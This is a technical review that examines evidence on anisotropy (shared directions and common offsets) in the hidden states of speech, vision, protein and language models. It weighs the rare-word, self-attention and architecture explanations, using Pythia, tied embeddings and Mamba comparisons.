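
Godey and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation explains part of the result, because it subtracts each coordinate's mean over a batch of examples and so removes a common offset. They note that this can't be the whole explanation, since ConvNeXt is isotropic without batch normalisation. The exception, ResNet-50, is also hard to explain this way because it uses batch normalisation throughout.

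ReLU could explain the exception more simply. Each block in a standard ResNet-50 ends with this function, which could create a common offset just as it does in untrained feed-forward networks. Blocks in EfficientNet, ConvNeXt and VAN do not end with one. The fall with depth would follow if coordinates in later layers were zero for most images, since two images would then share fewer active coordinates. This explanation requires neither attention nor skewed frequencies, but the survey did not test it.

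### Silence, padding and background

Some of the similarity could come from the data, because two frames of silence sound alike and two patches of blue sky look alike. If a share $p$ of all frames have the same vector and the rest are spread evenly over all directions, the average cosine is $p^2$. Silence would have to make up about 45 per cent of the frames to produce an average cosine of 0.2 by itself. At 15 per cent, it would contribute about 0.02.

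Whisper is a special case because it expects 30 seconds of audio. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) pads or cuts Whisper's input to 3,000 frames and acknowledges that its averages included padded positions. With a five-second clip, five-sixths of the positions are padding. If all of those had the same vector, the average cosine would be 0.69 even if the speech frames were perfectly isotropic. Godey and colleagues don't mention excluding padding, so their Whisper figures are hard to interpret.

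Background in images is a weaker explanation. Sky, grass and walls do not look alike. If half of all patches were background, split equally among five kinds with perpendicular vectors, they would add only 0.05 to the average cosine. More importantly, most of the convolutional networks had average cosines near zero on the same photographs. Similar backgrounds are therefore not enough to produce anisotropy, although a transformer might amplify their effect.

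Two other possible causes seem minor. Some vision transformers produce a few patches with abnormally long vectors, which *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) examines in DINOv2 and other models. If such patches made up 2 per cent of the total and all pointed the same way, they would add only 0.0004 to the average cosine. Patch position does not seem to create the dominant directions either. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) applied principal component analysis to DINOv2's patches within single images and found that position correlated on average with the third and fifth components, not with the largest.

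### Does anisotropy follow the common offset?

If a common offset causes anisotropy, layers with a larger offset should have a higher average cosine. To test this, Godey and colleagues ranked each model's layers by the length of the mean hidden state and by average cosine. They reported the p-value of the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the two rankings agree.

The rank correlation was significant for the subword models except GPT-2, and for the character and byte models except CANINE-c and MANTa-LM. It was not significant for HuBERT or the base version of Whisper. For GPT-2, the Pearson correlation, which measures straight-line relationships, gave a conflicting result, and the researchers doubt that the rank test suits this model.

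Godey and colleagues changed their reading of the vision results between versions of the paper. In 2023, they wrote that the offset could explain the anisotropy of some convolutional networks but not that of vision transformers. In 2024, they wrote that the correlation was generally absent in convolutional networks, "contrary to" vision transformers. They gave no reason for the reversal, so the vision results are weak evidence.

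A more basic problem with the test is that the length of the mean hidden state depends partly on how long the hidden states are, whereas a high average cosine always implies a shared direction. Suppose the vectors in an early layer have length 10 and their mean has length 5, while in a later layer they have length 100 and their mean has length 30. The average cosine falls from 0.25 to 0.09 while the mean becomes six times longer. Hidden states often grow with depth because residual connections keep adding to them. Dividing the length of the mean by the typical length of a hidden state would have avoided most of this problem.

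The p-values also depend on how many layers a model has. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.56 with 13 data points (12 layers and the input), but about 0.79 with seven, as in a six-layer encoder. A model with few layers can therefore fail the test even when the relationship is fairly strong. A p-value also does not indicate whether a correlation is positive or negative.

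Godey and colleagues conclude that anisotropy does not always correlate with drift. That is true of the quantities they compared, but it doesn't mean that HuBERT or CANINE-c has a high average cosine without a common direction. A correlation across layers also can't show how each model acquires that direction, which is the more useful question.

### Later measurements in speech and proteins

Later work on speech is consistent with the survey. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) measured XLSR-53, a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 56,000 hours of audio in 53 languages. They drew 1,000 pairs of frames from 1,000 Spanish recordings in Common Voice and obtained an anisotropy score of 0.46. Their printed formula averages $1 - \cos$, but they interpret values near 1 as highly anisotropic, which would make sense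 only if the score were the average cosine. The average cosine was therefore either 0.46 or 0.54, both well above the survey's lower bound of 0.2. Almost no pair had a negative cosine, and the last layers were the most anisotropic.

They also measured the similarity between frames from the same recording and between frames from different recordings, and the two distributions were close. Rank collapse alone would make frames from the same recording much more similar than frames from different ones, and so would a shared voice or microphone. The similarity in XLSR-53 instead seems to extend across the whole corpus.

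Part of the anisotropy probably comes from outlier features. In layer 10, for example, the coordinate with the highest mean averaged 86, while the second highest averaged 15 and the median was 0.9. The top coordinate is at most about ten times the second in Rosina Fernandez and colleagues' table, although they describe the gap as several orders of magnitude. In most layers, the top coordinate is closer to a hundred times the median.

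In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied a different measure to speech models, IsoScore, which ignores any common offset. They used 250,000 frames of English audiobooks to test five transformers, including HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and CPC-big, a recurrent model without self-attention. Scores ranged from nearly 0 to 0.18, about the same range as for text models.

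Mohamed and colleagues also tested a HuBERT model with random weights, and its IsoScores were comparable to those of the trained models. Low IsoScores in speech therefore don't require training on skewed targets or training that sharpens attention. One likely reason is that audio varies mainly in a few ways, and a random network preserves much of that structure. IsoScore does not measure average cosine similarity, so this result can't explain the high average cosines in the survey.

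Some speech researchers now routinely correct for anisotropy. For instance, *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) whitens the hidden states, centring the data and equalising the variance in every direction, before comparing them by cosine similarity.

Proteins are a useful test because they are built from only 20 standard amino acids. *A Look at the Isotropy of Pretrained Protein Language Models* (Hakim, Roy and Rahman, 2025) studied models on roughly 570,000 proteins from the curated database SwissProt. Three of the models, ProtBERT, ProtBERT-BFD and ProtXLNet, use standard language-model architectures and treat each amino acid as a token. The paper averaged each protein's token vectors into one vector and calculated the IsoScore of the results. The scores ranged from 0.0015 to 0.0040, equivalent to using 3 to 6 of 1,024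 dimensions. The token vectors of each amino acid, scored separately, used about 14 dimensions on average.

A token's rarity made little difference to its IsoScore. In ProtBERT, the token vectors of leucine, the most common amino acid in SwissProt, scored 0.0139, and those of tryptophan, the rarest, scored 0.0128. This is hard to reconcile with a version of the rare-word account in which rarity causes uneven spread. But Hakim and colleagues tabulate only IsoScores, so their results don't show whether protein models have a common offset.

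The fourth model, ProteinBERT, scored 0.23, equivalent to 120 of its 512 dimensions. Hakim and colleagues credit its different architecture and its additional training on descriptions of what proteins do. ProteinBERT replaces self-attention between all pairs of tokens with convolutions and a simpler form of attention. It also produces a vector for the whole protein directly instead of averaging token vectors. We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences matters, so it isn't clear evidence for the self-attention account.

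### What the models learned to predict

How far these results refute the rare-word account depends on what each model predicts, because the softmax argument requires only targets with unequal frequencies, which need not be words. The table lists each surveyed model's usual training targets, how evenly they occur, and what Godey and colleagues found.

| Model | Training target | Frequencies of targets | Average cosine |
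|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterBERT | Words | Many rare items | High in some layers |
| CANINE-s | Subwords | Many rare items | High in some layers |
| CANINE-c | Characters in about 100 languages | Many rare items | Higher still |
| MANTa-LM, ByT5 | Bytes | Very uneven | Higher still |
| Whisper | Text tokens | Many rare items | At least 0.2 in every layer |
| HuBERT | Cluster codes for sounds | Moderately uneven | At least 0.2 in every layer |
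| wav2vec 2.0 | The right code among distractors | Training encourages even use | At least 0.2 in every layer |
| BEiT | Codes for image patches | Probably fairly even | High in some layers |
| DeiT | Image classes | Nearly even | High in some layers |
| ViT | Image classes | Nearly even | Low in every layer |
| MiT, CvT | Image classes | Nearly even | Near 0 |
| EfficientNet, ConvNeXt, VAN | Image classes | Nearly even | Near 0 |
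| ResNet-50 | Image classes | Nearly even | High, falling with depth |

The character and byte models are a weaker challenge to the rare-word account than they first appear, because their vocabularies also contain many rare symbols. The threshold frequency $1/V$, below which a symbol's row initially moves away from the mean hidden state, is about 0.4 per cent for bytes. In English text, only about 25 of the 256 byte values exceed this threshold: the space, most lower-case letters, the comma and the full stop. The other 90 per cent of rows initially move away together, almost the same share as the 91 per cent calculated earlier for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Thirteen byte values never occur in valid UTF-8 text, so ByT5's vocabulary includes some items that are never correct. CANINE-c was trained on Wikipedia in about a hundred languages, which together use thousands of rare characters.

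Whisper doesn't test the rare-word account, because it outputs text tokens from a vocabulary much like GPT-2's. HuBERT is a better test. An algorithm first sorts audio frames into a few hundred clusters, and HuBERT then predicts which cluster a hidden stretch of sound belongs to. Takamichi, Maeda and colleagues (2023), in *Do learned speech symbols follow Zipf's law?*, sorted HuBERT's own hidden states into 200 clusters and counted the resulting codes in Japanese and English speech. The frequencies of nine-code sequences, which are about as long as a word, followed a power law, though not exactly Zipf's law. Short code sequences in English had a convex distribution, as English letters do. Takamichi and colleagues merged repeated codes before counting, which understates how common silence and long vowels are. HuBERT's targets are therefore unevenly distributed but probably lack a long tail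 of rare items.

Codes for image patches seem to be used more evenly. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona and colleagues, 2024) examined five systems that convert images into codes, with vocabularies of 1,024 to 16,384 items. Most codes occurred about equally often, and nearly all appeared within the first 100 images. The abstract describes visual tokens as Zipfian, but the measurements support this only for sequences of three or more tokens. Chan and colleagues did not test the system that provides BEiT's targets, so the table's entry for that system is an educated guess.

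The best counterexamples are wav2vec 2.0 and DeiT. In its initial training, wav2vec 2.0 has to pick the correct code for a hidden frame from a set that includes distractors from the same recording. A common sound is a distractor about as often as it is the right answer, so always scoring common sounds higher would not help. This removes the main reason for an offset that encodes frequency. Another loss term encourages the model to use all its codes equally. Some released versions of wav2vec 2.0 were later trained to transcribe speech, and Godey and colleagues do not specify which version they used. But XLSR-53 had only the initial training, and its average cosine was about 0.5.

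DeiT learns to classify photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, each with 732 to 1,300 training images. No class is rare, so the rows of the output matrix are unlikely to drift together. DeiT also makes its prediction from a class token, so the output matrix never multiplies the patch vectors. DeiT's high average cosines therefore need another explanation.

DeiT is not typical of image classifiers, though. Eight of the surveyed models learn to predict image classes, and six of them had average cosines that were low or near zero. The rare-word account would predict low values for all eight. The self-attention account would predict high values for ViT, DeiT, MiT and CvT and low values for the other four, which makes it wrong about ViT, MiT, CvT and ResNet-50. Measured this way, balanced targets are a better guide to the vision results than attention is. (Some of these models may have had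 earlier training on a larger and less balanced version of ImageNet, which would complicate the count.)

The survey rules out rare subwords as the only cause of anisotropy, and Godey and colleagues word their own conclusion about data distributions the same way. Skewed targets could still be an important cause in text models, all of which have them. A more direct test would be to train DeiT twice on equal numbers of photographs, once with balanced classes and once with a few common classes and many rare ones. If both models had the same average cosine, target frequencies would not explain it.

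## Can a trained transformer be isotropic?

The best-known candidates for an isotropic transformer are the larger Pythia models. They have self-attention in every layer and predict text from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so both older accounts suggest they should be strongly anisotropic. Machina and Mercer found little anisotropy in the vectors these models use to make predictions. But other measurements, including some of their own, show that the middle layers of the same models are highly anisotropic.

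### The Pythia measurements

EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on a text collection called the Pile, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Machina and Mercer took about 425 million sentences from eight parts of the Pile, including emails, Wikipedia and European Parliament records, and ran them through five of the models. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they used only the four smallest parts. At each layer, they calculated both the average cosine similarity between all tokens and the average between occurrences of the same token. The type of text made no significant difference.

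They also calculated $I(W)$ for the embedding and unembedding matrices. The embedding matrices were nearly isotropic at every size. The table shows the rest of the results.

| Pythia model | Average cosine, middle layers | Average cosine, final hidden states | I(W), unembedding matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | Fairly low | High, after a sharp jump | Near 0 |
| 160M | Fairly low | High, after a sharp jump | Low |
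| 410M | Fairly low | Fairly low | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| 1.4B | High | Much lower, after a sharp drop | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| 6.9B | Very high | 0.14 | About 0.77 |

(For the three smallest models, the paper's text attributes the low middle-layer values to the same-token measure. This hardly matters, because the average cosine over all tokens can't exceed the frequency-weighted average of the same-token values.)

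The highest $I(W)$ in earlier work was 0.52. Machina and Mercer also tested Meta's OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and GPT-NeoX-20B. GPT-NeoX-20B, an earlier EleutherAI model with nearly the same design as Pythia, came closest to the large Pythia models but was clearly less isotropic.

The final hidden states of Pythia-6.9B are mildly anisotropic by average cosine. Their average of 0.14 is low for a language model, but two random vectors with the same 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016. If all the states are about equally long, their common offset accounts for 14 per cent of their squared length. In the survey of speech models, Godey and colleagues treated averages of 0.2 as clear anisotropy. The image encoder MiT is a clearer example of isotropy, with an average near zero in every layer.

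Machina and Mercer followed the final hidden states of two models through training, and neither model became steadily more anisotropic from the start. In the 70M model, the average cosine rose sharply in the middle third of training and then kept rising slowly. In the 410M model, it fell for the first two-thirds, rose for a while and then fell again.

They also compared $I(W)$ at each checkpoint with accuracy on classification tasks. The correlations were between 0.75 and 0.99 for the 70M model, but ranged from −0.98 to 0.94 across tasks for the 6.9B model. Machina and Mercer conclude that a steady increase in anisotropy indicates falling performance, while small changes mean little. The correlations are weak evidence for this even in the 70M model, because any two quantities that drift during the same training run will correlate. For the same reason, the 6.9B model's correlation of −0.98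 on a science quiz is weak evidence that anisotropy improves science knowledge.

### The final layer normalisation

Gao and colleagues had argued that the final layer normalisation practically guarantees a shared direction among the last hidden states. Its bias $b$ gives every final state $x_i$ the same component, $\beta$, along the vector $(1/g_1, \dots, 1/g_d)$, where $g$ is the gain. Machina and Mercer examined how much this matters. For a large number $n$ of states, the shared component means that

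$$\text{average cosine} \;\geq\; \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\beta}{\lVert x_i\rVert}\right)^2$$

The rest of $b$ also shifts every state in the same way. If the normalised vectors, before the gain and bias, average to zero across tokens and have coordinates of similar size, the whole bias produces an average cosine of about

$$\frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{\lVert b\rVert^2 + \lVert g\rVert^2}$$

A bias one-tenth as long as the gain contributes 0.01, and one of equal length contributes 0.5. To produce Pythia-6.9B's 0.14 by itself, the bias would have to be about 0.4 times as long as the gain.

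The measured parameters fit this analysis. The larger Pythia models, unlike the 70M and 160M models, had the shortest biases of all the models tested, both absolutely and relative to their gains. As the 70M model became anisotropic, both its bias and its gain grew. In the 410M and 6.9B models, the gain grew steadily but the bias stayed short.

Machina and Mercer go too far in describing the large models as optimising their final layer normalisation for isotropy. The training loss doesn't reward isotropy, and they offer no theoretical reason why this would happen. A short bias vector also can't remove an existing offset. The middle layers of the 1.4B and 6.9B models have a large one, so something must remove most of it near the end of the network.

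The last transformer layer could do this by adding the negative of the offset. The gain could also help if the offset is concentrated in a few coordinates. Suppose that in a state of 2,048 numbers, one coordinate is always 90 and the others vary around zero with a variance of 1. The average cosine is then 0.80, and a gain of 0.1 on that coordinate, with 1 on the rest, reduces it to 0.04. However, Machina and Mercer looked for outlying coordinates in the layer-normalisation parameters and found no link between their presence and isotropy, so cancellation by the last layer seems more likely.

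A model may remove the offset at this point because a large one would usually distort its predictions. An offset $c$ in the final hidden states adds $c \cdot w_j$ to word $j$'s score in every context, though some of this helps the model get word frequencies right. An offset in a middle layer doesn't distort the predictions if later layers remove it. This explanation is untested, and it doesn't explain why the two smallest models don't remove their offsets.

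Small models may be anisotropic because they have too few dimensions. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) links the decline in small Pythia models' performance late in training to their narrow hidden states. It reports strong anisotropy in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 but not in OPT-125M. Those two models and Pythia-160M all have 768-dimensional hidden states, so width can't be the only factor.

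### Are untied matrices the reason?

Machina and Mercer suspect that the large Pythia models are isotropic because they have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B tie theirs and are less isotropic. Untying adds relatively few parameters to large models, 3.1 per cent for OPT-6.7B and 4.2 per cent for Falcon-7B. But Machina and Mercer ran no experiment that changed only the tying, and they say one is needed.

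The paper's own results show that untying isn't enough. Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M are untied, yet they were the least isotropic models in the comparison. GPT-NeoX-20B is also untied, and its architecture, data and training are close to Pythia's, but its $I(W)$ was clearly lower. The paper also mentions a later untied model from the LLM360 project with poor isotropy. That model doesn't end in layer normalisation, so it differs from Pythia in at least one other relevant way.

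Untying isn't necessary for a high $I(W)$ either. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained a tied 125-million-parameter model with Coupled Adam, and it reached 0.83, slightly above the best Pythia model.

Other training settings may have helped Pythia. Kulkarni and colleagues found that effective rank stayed higher when batches were large and when the learning rate fell to 10 per cent of its peak instead of nearly zero. According to Razzhigaev and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B trained with batches of 1,024 sequences and a final learning rate of 10 per cent of the peak. But the smallest Pythia models used the same batch size, so batch size doesn't explain their collapse.

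*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) surveys dozens of recent open models, and its results seem at first to support the suspicion about tying. It calculates the cosines between all pairs of rows in each model's input embedding matrix. Its summary statistic, $\varepsilon$, is the mean cosine plus two standard deviations, which would be $2/\sqrt{d}$ for random vectors. Since a standard deviation can't be negative, the mean cosine is never above $\varepsilon$.

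The models fell into two groups, one with $\varepsilon$ above 0.2 and one with $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. Nearly all the models in the high group tie their matrices. The table shows some examples. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B as untied.

| Model | Width | Matrices | ε | ε for random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | Tied | 0.28 | 0.04 |
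| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | Untied | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | Tied | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | Tied | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 2,880 | Untied | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5,120 | Untied | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,168 | Untied | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The contrast between Llama 3.2 1B and TinyLlama is striking because they have the same width and similar sizes. But Gemma 3 27B has tied embeddings and is nearly isotropic by this measure, while GPT OSS 20B has untied embeddings and isn't. Guha acknowledges exceptions in both directions and leaves the cause open.

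The comparison also mixes two kinds of matrix. A tied model's input matrix is also its output matrix, whereas an untied input matrix can remain close to its random, nearly isotropic starting point. Untied input and output matrices also end up quite different. In Pythia-2.8B, Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.44 between a token's input and output vectors, even after finding the best linear map between the matrices. Guha's high and low groups may therefore mostly reflect the difference between output and input matrices. They don't confirm Machina and Mercer's suspicion that untying makes the output matrix more isotropic.

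### Inside the same models

Using Wikipedia text, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the first-component share peaked in the middle layers of decoders including OPT, Llama 2, GPT-J and Falcon-7B. They also followed Pythia-2.8B and BLOOM-3B through training, and in both models the share grew and then stabilised. BLOOM has tied embeddings and Pythia doesn't, so this growth doesn't depend on tying.

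Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, computed about 500,000 hidden states of Pythia-1.4B for educational web pages and found one dominant direction, with a high first-component share and a low IsoScore. Repeating the calculation on five different samples of text changed each measure by less than 1 per cent on average, so sampling noise can't explain the result. Falcon, Llama 3 and Qwen2 also had a dominant direction.

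In the Pythia checkpoints, IsoScore and the first-component share settled within the first quarter of training. Effective rank rose and then fell. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite Machina and Mercer's result and accept that Pythia is less anisotropic than other transformers, but they find it much more anisotropic than Mamba, a language model without self-attention.

These results are consistent with those of Machina and Mercer, who found low average cosines in the final hidden states but high ones in the middle layers. Together, the two studies show that the middle layers of Pythia-1.4B have both a large common offset and a dominant direction.

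The dominant direction might come from very few tokens. Many decoders give the first token of a text an abnormally long hidden state, with a few coordinates (massive activations) far larger than the rest. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used 1,500 texts, so about one token in 330 was the first in its text. If those tokens' states were 30 times as far from the mean as typical states, they would put about 73 per cent of the variance into a single direction but change the average cosine by only about 0.01. Neither Ben-Artzy and Schwartz nor Razzhigaev and colleagues mention leaving out first tokens. Recalculating the first-component share without first tokens would show whether ordinary tokens also have a dominant direction.

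However, first tokens can't explain a high average cosine in the middle layers. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports averages above 0.85 at mid-depth for every model in five families, which include Qwen3, BLOOM, OPT and XGLM. The lowest peak was 0.86, in BLOOM-560M. The average in XGLM-4.5B dipped to 0.57 partway through the network, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about every model, but 0.57 is still high.

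The Qwen3 results are especially useful alongside Guha's. Qwen3-8B has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.06, so the average cosine between its input embeddings is at most 0.06, yet the average cosine between its hidden states at mid-depth is above 0.85. Under Zipf's law, pairs of identical tokens in running text would raise the input average by only about 0.01. The layers must therefore create most of the common offset, or greatly amplify a small one, rather than just preserve an offset already in the vocabulary.

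Not every study finds the middle layers most anisotropic. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) reports that IsoScore rises through the early layers, peaks, and then drops sharply between two neighbouring layers in the middle or later part of the network. In one example, the drop came between layers 23 and 24, just as the hidden states separated into clusters for different classes. Preventing the drop made the model perform significantly worse.

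The inputs may explain the different profile. If a set of examples contains only a few classes, separating those classes puts much of the variance into the few directions between the class averages, which lowers IsoScore. Ordinary web pages have no such small set of classes. The drop in IsoScore may therefore depend on the task, while Razzhigaev and colleagues found the middle-layer peak on general text.

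### What the counterexample refutes

Whether the large Pythia models are isotropic depends on the layer and the measure:

| Part of the model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding matrix | I(W) | Nearly isotropic |
| Middle layers, 1.4B and 6.9B | Average cosine | Large common offset |
| Middle layers, 1.4B | First-component share and IsoScore | Dominant direction |
| Final hidden states, 6.9B | Average cosine | Small common offset |
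| Unembedding matrix, 410M and above | I(W) | Fairly isotropic, and nearly perfect after centring |

Not every trained transformer has strongly anisotropic final hidden states and a strongly anisotropic unembedding matrix. The large Pythia models also count against the simplest version of the rare-word account. They learned from text with skewed word frequencies, using a softmax and a version of Adam, but their output matrices did not collapse into a narrow cone. Those conditions may still push a matrix towards anisotropy, but other factors can evidently outweigh them.

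The 1.4B and 6.9B models are consistent with the weaker claim that every trained transformer language model must have at least one anisotropic layer. They are also consistent with Godey and colleagues' argument that anisotropy helps attention, because no attention layer takes the final hidden states as input. If attention benefits from a common offset, we would expect to find the offset in the layers that feed attention, which is where these larger models have it.

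The two smallest Pythia models have the opposite profile. Their average cosine is fairly low in the middle layers and jumps at the end, as we would expect if predicting rare words caused the anisotropy. But all the Pythia models have self-attention, the same vocabulary and untied matrices, so those features alone can't explain why the profile reverses with size.

Pythia-410M is the hardest model for the self-attention account to explain. Its average cosine stays fairly low in most of its 24 layers and at the end, so a transformer language model can apparently work without a large common offset in most of the layers that feed attention. It may still have a dominant direction, since Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found one in transformers of several sizes. Pythia models are also all decoders, and Machina and Mercer knew of no comparable example among models that learn by filling in blanks, as BERT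 does.

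## Do language models without self-attention have it?

Language models without self-attention should be isotropic if self-attention causes anisotropy, but anisotropic if the cause is predicting words from a skewed vocabulary. The convolutional vision networks that Godey and colleagues tested can't settle this, because they neither use self-attention nor predict words. Older language models without self-attention have a common offset, which counts against attention as the only cause. Newer ones such as Mamba lack the dominant direction found in comparable transformers, which suggests that attention contributes. It is much less clear whether Mamba also has a common offset.

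### Skip-gram word vectors

The earliest evidence comes from a method with no layers at all. Skip-gram with negative sampling, a version of Word2Vec, learns a word vector $w_i$ and a context vector $c_i$ for each vocabulary item. Whenever word $j$ occurs near word $i$, training moves $w_i$ towards $c_j$. It also draws $S$ random words, the negative samples, and moves $w_i$ away from their context vectors. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the step is proportional to

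$$\left(1-\sigma(w_i \cdot c_j)\right) c_j \;-\; \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sigma(w_i \cdot c_s)\, c_s$$

Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, trained 50-dimensional vectors on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 70,000 words. The word vectors all pointed in roughly the same direction, and the context vectors pointed the opposite way. Word frequency made little difference, as both the hundred most common words and the rare words had large positive dot products with the mean word vector.

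This resembles the cone that Gao and colleagues found in transformers, but the cause is probably different. At the start of training, every dot product is near zero and every $\sigma$ is near 0.5, so with $S = 5$ the five pushes outweigh the one pull. The two sets of vectors move apart until their dot products are negative enough to weaken the pushes. Setting the average step for a pair of words to zero gives the balance point:

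$$w_i \cdot c_j = \log\frac{P(j \mid i)}{q_j} - \log S$$

Here $P(j \mid i)$ is the share of word $i$'s neighbours that are word $j$, and $q_j$ is the probability of drawing $j$ as a negative sample. If they are equal, the target is $-\log S$, which is −1.6 for $S = 5$ negative samples and −2.7 for $S = 15$. Most word vectors therefore need negative dot products with most context vectors, which is easy to achieve by giving the two sets opposite offsets.

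This matches experiments in which Mimno and Thompson varied $S$ from 1 to 15, with ten random starts for each value. The average dot product with the mean vector rose with $S$, while the number of dimensions had a much smaller effect.

A full softmax creates no such pressure, because only differences between scores matter. Skewed word frequencies aren't enough to produce a cone: GloVe also learns from word co-occurrence, and it didn't produce one. So although skip-gram shows that a cone can form without attention, it is poor evidence for the rare-word account, especially since its cone includes the frequent words.

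It also complicates Gao and colleagues' finding that Word2Vec vectors, unlike transformer embeddings, are spread around the origin. They judged this from a two-dimensional projection. They also did not specify the number of negative samples, so different training settings may explain the disagreement.

### Recurrent language models

ELMo, which is closer to a modern language model, reads each sentence in both directions with two layers of LSTMs and learns by predicting words. Ethayarajh found an average cosine similarity above zero in both recurrent layers, and it generally rose with depth, as in GPT-2 and BERT. The study plots these values but doesn't tabulate them. ELMo's input layer was isotropic, so the common offset must arise in the recurrent layers. Hidden states can evidently acquire such an offset without self-attention.

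Anisotropy in a model without self-attention doesn't show that word prediction is the cause, because each state in a recurrent network also combines information from many earlier words. Averaging strengthens whatever those inputs share, as it does in untrained attention. Words from the same sentence became more alike in ELMo's upper layers, whereas in GPT-2 they were no more alike than random words. The measure compares each word's vector with the sentence mean, which includes that vector, so even a sentence of ten perpendicular vectors would score 0.32. This inflates the scores but can't explain why they rise from layer to layer.

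ELMo may have a common offset without a dominant direction. Ethayarajh also calculated, for each word, the first component's share of the variance across its occurrences. This share averaged less than 5 per cent in every layer of ELMo and BERT, but about 30 per cent in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2. The low values are suspicious because the share can't be less than about $1/n$ for a word with $n$ occurrences. An average below 5 per cent would require most words to have more than 20 occurrences, and the study included words with as few as five contexts. The contrast between the models is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. If the contrast is real, self-attention alone doesn't produce a dominant direction, since BERT has attention too.

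Recurrent models also show signs of the degeneration that Gao and colleagues described. Their own evidence for this is thin, consisting of one sentence about an LSTM translation model that still used attention to read the source text. Zhang and colleagues provide a better test with AWD-LSTM, a recurrent language model that has no attention and ties its weights. In a projection of its word embeddings, words grouped by frequency, with the rare ones clustered together.

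The hidden states are more informative. Zhang and colleagues report that two final hidden states almost always had a positive dot product. If these 400-dimensional states spread evenly around a common offset, their average cosine would have to exceed about 0.12 for fewer than 1 per cent of pairs to have a negative cosine. An uneven spread would generally require a higher average. Zhang and colleagues also found that a uniformly negative direction almost always exists in practice, even without layer normalisation, so the rare-word argument does not depend on the normalisation bias.

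The clustering doesn't require Adam either. AWD-LSTM trains with averaged stochastic gradient descent, which can still move the embeddings of rare words in one direction and those of frequent words in the opposite direction. The projection is consistent with this, but it can't show whether the whole vocabulary shares an offset, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first.

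The clustering may do little harm in these models. Gao and colleagues attributed a 1.7-point improvement in AWD-LSTM's perplexity on WikiText-2 to their cosine penalty. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison using the same PyTorch version for both models, because they had found that the version alone could noticeably change the results. The penalty then lowered perplexity only from 64.30 to 64.13, and without a final round of fine-tuning it raised perplexity from 65.39 to 65.54.

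### Mamba and FalconMamba

Mamba is a state-space model, which carries context forward in a recurrent state $s_t$:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the input for token $t$, and the three matrices depend on that input, so the model can retain information selectively. The recurrent state stays inside the block. Each block adds its output to the token's hidden state, as a transformer layer does, so the hidden states of both architectures can be compared layer by layer.

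Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B, and Falcon-7B with FalconMamba-7B, on the same educational web pages. The state-space models had higher effective rank than the transformers of the same size in all but the final layers. They also had much higher IsoScores and no comparable dominant direction. Model size made little difference to IsoScore or the first-component share, and the Mamba measurements varied little between samples of text.

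Pythia and Mamba are the better pair to compare because they share a tokenizer and were both trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile. The word frequencies in their training data were practically the same, so skewed frequencies alone can't explain Pythia's dominant direction. The Falcon comparison is weaker because FalconMamba was trained on several times as much text and a different mixture.

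But comparing Pythia with Mamba can't isolate the effect of attention, because the models differ in other ways too. A transformer layer contains attention and a feed-forward network. A Mamba block replaces both with a single unit made up of an input projection, a short convolution, the recurrence and an output projection. Mamba therefore lacks the separate feed-forward networks, which Li and colleagues identified as the source of the common offset in untrained transformers. Mamba-1.4B also has no bias in its normalisation, and it has 48 blocks where Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers.

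### Attention layers inside Jamba2

Jamba2 is a hybrid model with Mamba and attention layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that the first-component share rose and the effective rank fell after each attention layer, and that the share then declined steadily across the following Mamba layers. Both kinds of layer were trained together on the same data with the same optimizer, so differences in training can't explain the pattern.

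Feed-forward networks might not explain the result either, because in the original Jamba design one follows every attention layer and every Mamba layer. If Jamba2 keeps that layout, the result is the best evidence that attention contributes to the dominant direction in trained language models. But only one in eight layers in the original design is an attention layer, so the result may depend on very few of them.

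The paper reports that IsoScore also increases after attention layers, which would mean that the hidden states spread more evenly. This seems to contradict the paper's conclusion. Such an increase is possible, but unlikely when one direction dominates. If the first component's share of the variance is $p$, the number of evenly used dimensions that IsoScore measures can't exceed $1/p^2$. Suppose an attention layer raises $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5. The number afterwards is at most 4, so it could have risen only if three or four directions already held nearly all the variance before the layer. The paper describes a shift toward anisotropy everywhere else, so "increase" is probably a mistake for "decrease", at least for IsoScore.

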